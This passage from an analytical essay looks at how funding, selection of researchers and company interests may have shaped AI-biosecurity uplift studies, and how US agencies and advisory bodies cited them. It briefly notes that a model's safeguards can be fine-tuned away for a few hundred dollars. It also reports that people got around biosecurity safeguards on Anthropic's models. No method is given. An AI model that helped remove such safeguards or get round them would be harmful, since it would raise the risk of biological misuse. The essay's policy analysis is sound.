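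Open Philanthropy also paid for at least one sceptical paper. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* cited a study funded by Open Philanthropy which argued that AI adds little to biological risk because the main obstacles are practical testing and logistics. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn cites to show that knowledge is not the main obstacle. The arguments are so similar that both commenters may have meant the same paper. This is only modest evidence, because a funder with hundreds of grants will support some dissent by accident. Funding also doesn't guarantee that a paper will be read, and 1a3orn found no mention of the institute's paper on two forums popular with people worried about AI.

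Grantees described considerable freedom. One, who had spent a year and a half at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project that the funder had requested, a set of case studies on standards. This grantee had never heard of colleagues choosing work to please the funder. The testimony is useful, but it covers only one organisation and comes from someone whose employer depended on the money.

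Jeff Kaufman's case is more persuasive. Kaufman criticised the MIT hackathon while working at SecureBio, and Open Philanthropy has given $570,000 for a project Kaufman leads on detecting new pathogens early. Kaufman either criticised the hackathon after receiving the grant or received the grant despite the criticism.

The later grants to SecureBio fit either explanation. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records a grant of $4 million over three years, awarded a year after 1a3orn's essay. A cynic could call the grant a reward, but a funder that still considered the group capable would also have made it.

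A much smaller grant suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't only looking for alarming numbers. In March 2025, it gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how experts working as a group perform on SecureBio's virology test, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025). A group should score higher than a virologist working alone, so the study would probably make the models look less impressive.

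### Choosing people who already agree

A funder can shape a field without ever asking for a particular result, simply by choosing whom to support. The Washington Examiner makes this point about politics, noting that donors often back people who already agree with them. Suppose 100 researchers could study a question, and 30 of them are worried about the risk. A funder supports half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others:

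- Worried: 0.5 × 30 = 15
- Not worried: 0.1 × 70 = 7

About two-thirds of the funded researchers are now worried, compared with 30% of the whole group. All of them may be honest and free to publish what they like, but anyone who judges expert opinion by counting the funded papers will overestimate how many experts are worried. The error is largest when few other funders support work on the question.

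There is some direct evidence that Open Philanthropy considered whether people shared its concerns, at least for its fellowships. Politico found an August 2022 document inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". According to the same document, the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both denied screening fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

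I think selection explains the record better than either of 1a3orn's hypotheses. It fits the grantee's account, because people who already share a funder's worry don't need instructions. It also fits RAND's null result, because honest researchers can worry about a risk and still report not finding it. It may also help explain the missing control groups, since a sceptic on the MIT team would probably have insisted on one.

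Selection is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any single result. A better test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who use the same study design. Some of the exaggeration may have been unrelated to funding. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* thought that people in AI safety had accepted headline results about biology because the subject was outside their field, and that secrecy made the results harder to check.

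If selection is the main problem, rules against interference by donors will not solve it. Paying sceptics to help design the studies would do more. How far readers should discount a study also depends on its design. Researchers' expectations can easily affect how someone interprets a chat log or words an abstract, but they have much less influence on a trial with random assignment, an internet-only control group and judges who do not know who used a model. The funding therefore gives readers more reason to doubt the conclusions of the MIT exercises than to doubt the scores from the later controlled trials.

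### Companies with a stake in the answer

OpenAI paid for its own trial of GPT-4 and could have benefited from either a reassuring or an alarming result. It was selling access to the model, so evidence of serious danger could have cost it money. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to require licences for AI developers. Critics told Politico that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. If so, an alarming result would have helped the company.

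OpenAI's write-up included both reassurance and warnings, so it could support either suspicion about the company's motives. Self-interest could explain either result, so it is a poor guide to whether the result was right. OpenAI's release of data from the trial is more helpful, because outsiders can repeat the analysis. They cannot tell whether the company would have published a much worse result, although in 2025 it did warn that its next models might be dangerous.

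Some critics worked for developers of open-weight models, including LeCun at Meta and some of the people who co-wrote the marginal-risk papers. Their self-interest is an equally poor basis for judging their arguments.

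## What governments took from the evidence

The MIT exercises had little visible influence on the main US federal documents about powerful AI models. RAND's null result had more, and officials sometimes took it to prove more than it could. This assessment relies on citations in official documents, which show that officials used a study, and on the sentences those citations support, which show how officials read it. Timing is much weaker evidence of influence, because the government began setting rules for these models in the same months that the disputed studies appeared.

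### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), paid special attention to biology:

- Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use. This applied until the government issued its own testing guidance.
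- The reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to make weapons, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.
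- Agencies that fund life-science research had to make sure that the researchers they paid bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders.

The order did not restrict open weights. It recognised "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president.

None of these provisions cites a study, so any influence from research can only be inferred. RAND's interim report came out two weeks before the order, leaving very little time for it to shape such a long document. RAND staff reportedly helped draft the order and may have known about the work earlier, but their involvement does not show what evidence persuaded the drafters. Amodei had also warned the Senate about the same danger in July.

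The order's definition of a dangerous model, which applies even if the developer has added safeguards, raises a similar problem. In a 2023 CNAS commentary, Paul Scharre explained this clause by noting that people can train safeguards away and that modifying a model can cost only a few hundred dollars. That is close to the MIT team's figure of $200, but Scharre was interpreting the order from outside the government.

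### How the Commerce Department read RAND's trial

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on information policy, received 332 public comments before publishing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

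The report cites RAND's final report in four endnotes, but not the two MIT exercises or OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. Some of the citations fit much better than others:

| Claim that cites RAND | What RAND's trial can support |
|---|---|
| It may be hard to monitor people who modify an open model | Very little, because RAND tested no modified models |
| Language models can repeat existing information or act as chemistry experts and laboratory assistants, and fine-tuning may add to the risk | Only the part about existing information, because the trial included no laboratory work or fine-tuning |
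| It is unclear what open models add to closed models and search engines | The uncertainty about search engines, but RAND did not compare open models with closed ones |
| Earlier tests may not cover every model that is or could become open | All of it, because RAND tested only two chatbots |

The last two claims rightly reflect the uncertainty left by the null result. But the NTIA also states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over the internet on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sentence's only endnote gives AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, as a possible counterexample. RAND's trial is the most likely basis for the claim, but 12 plans for biological attacks cannot show that no model helps with any of these weapons. The claim also conflicts with the report's statement that the comparison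 with search engines is unclear. OpenAI's trial would have been a reason for caution, since people with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on average.

The NTIA did use work by people worried about open release, but mostly for other points. It cites Seger and colleagues on how easily people can remove safeguards, and Sandbrink for an argument it attributes to "some experts". For the cost of removing safeguards, it cites a study of a smaller Llama 2 model rather than the MIT paper. So the NTIA drew mainly on the best-supported premise in this literature, that people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released.

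### Why the NTIA advised monitoring

The NTIA adopted a strict version of the marginal-risk framework, counting a risk only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from open models already available. By that standard, a study of an existing model can provide little evidence about the next one. The NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

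The NTIA proposed testing the best closed models as an early warning, because open models usually match them later. Commenters' estimates of the delay ranged from six months to a year and a half. The NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway", since a restriction works best before any open model has the capability in question.

That plan requires the government to act quickly. The delay was roughly four to eight months in the more recent measurements described earlier, and the NTIA took five months just to go from its request for comments to its report. The NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its advice was reasonable given the evidence, but it depended on an early-warning system that did not yet exist.

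An appendix shows how such a system could lead to a restriction. Its example depends on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. Suppose someone with a master's degree could succeed using materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions. The government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the government would not act when models enabled someone with a master's degree, but would restrict them once they enabled a hobbyist or an average adult. The NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but it is useful because it sets out in advance which results would matter. Active Site later ran a trial to gather some of the evidence this would require, for novices.

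Several of the NTIA's reasons for not restricting weights had nothing to do with the biosecurity studies. It thought restrictions might slow safety research and drive investment abroad, while other countries continued to release models. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as free speech. So although the citations show that officials used RAND's trial, the NTIA might well have given the same advice without it.

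Even some biosecurity specialists did not ask for immediate restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked the government to consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in future. In a passage the NTIA quotes, the centre also complained that no study had measured how much a model's training on material such as virology papers would add to weapons development. The MIT hackathon had not measured this either.

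The centre was also worried about Evo, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Within a month of its release, people had fine-tuned Evo on data about the outer shells of viruses that infect humans. This shows how quickly others can extend a model beyond what its developer intended, though it does not show that the new version was dangerous. Evo has about 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition of a dangerous model, which starts at "tens of billions". The NTIA discussed such tools anyway, but a rule based on that definition would not have covered Evo.

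The NTIA's publicity was more favourable to open release than its analysis. A fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) described the report's recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. The report supports openness for now but allows for restrictions on some future models.

### What advisory bodies concluded

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, used RAND's result even more quickly. Its staff paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) appeared within a week of RAND's final report and cites RAND and a magazine article for the statement that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. The paper does not necessarily represent the commission's official position.

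The staff reasoned that models provide no information or instructions for laboratory work beyond what is already online. RAND's trial could not establish the claim about laboratory work. The staff also overlooked Gopal and colleagues' argument that a model can be dangerous simply by making existing information easier to use.

The NSCEB paper warns that a chatbot might make novices wrongly believe they know enough to build a weapon, but it lists no current concern about experts using chatbots. OpenAI's trial, published at the end of the same month, found a larger gain among experts than among students, although the experts also had a less restricted model.

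The staff were more worried about experts using biological design tools, and others shared this view. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere did not think the language models of the time increased the risk of a bioweapon. Biosecurity experts were calling for national rules on AI models used in biology.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the study that Biden's order had requested, also concentrated on these tools. It found that biological models were still limited in their ability to predict how a pathogen would cause disease or spread. Because that finding is about specialised tools rather than chatbots, neither side can use it to judge the uplift trials.

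The report's policy advice resembles the NTIA's. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, the report recommends an "if-then" approach instead of blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. For example, if researchers collect a dataset that could make a dangerous capability possible, the government should start watching for that capability.

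Experts had become more worried about language models by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, points to the precautionary safeguards that several developers added in 2025, and says that it is hard to tell how far material obstacles still hold attackers back. This view rests more on newer models and companies' own tests than on the disputed studies of 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that several workshop participants had emphasised that language models could lower knowledge barriers, including for malicious users, though this was expert opinion rather than a new measurement of uplift.

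### California's bill and federal policy since 2025

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against "critical harms", including biological weapons that cause mass casualties. Its findings included a warning that future AI might help people create such weapons, but the bill cited none of the disputed studies, though some supporters may have had them in mind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in high-risk settings. He also said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence.

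President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. It also warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. In response, it proposed to require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and to have the government test advanced models for security risks.

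Biden's order had also promoted DNA screening and left open weights unrestricted. Many people who feared open release wanted screening too, so the two administrations' similar policies do not show that either accepted the critics' case.

Trump signed another order on powerful models in June 2026, allowing companies to give the government access a month before release. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, the White House said the order called for officials to work with companies on software vulnerabilities found by models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That is a cybersecurity reason, so although the order followed several years of warnings about bioweapons, it is not evidence that the biological studies had persuaded the government.

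The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* tells lawmakers that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around biosecurity safeguards on its models. This supports the critics' point about closed models' safeguards, although Anthropic was able to detect the misuse.
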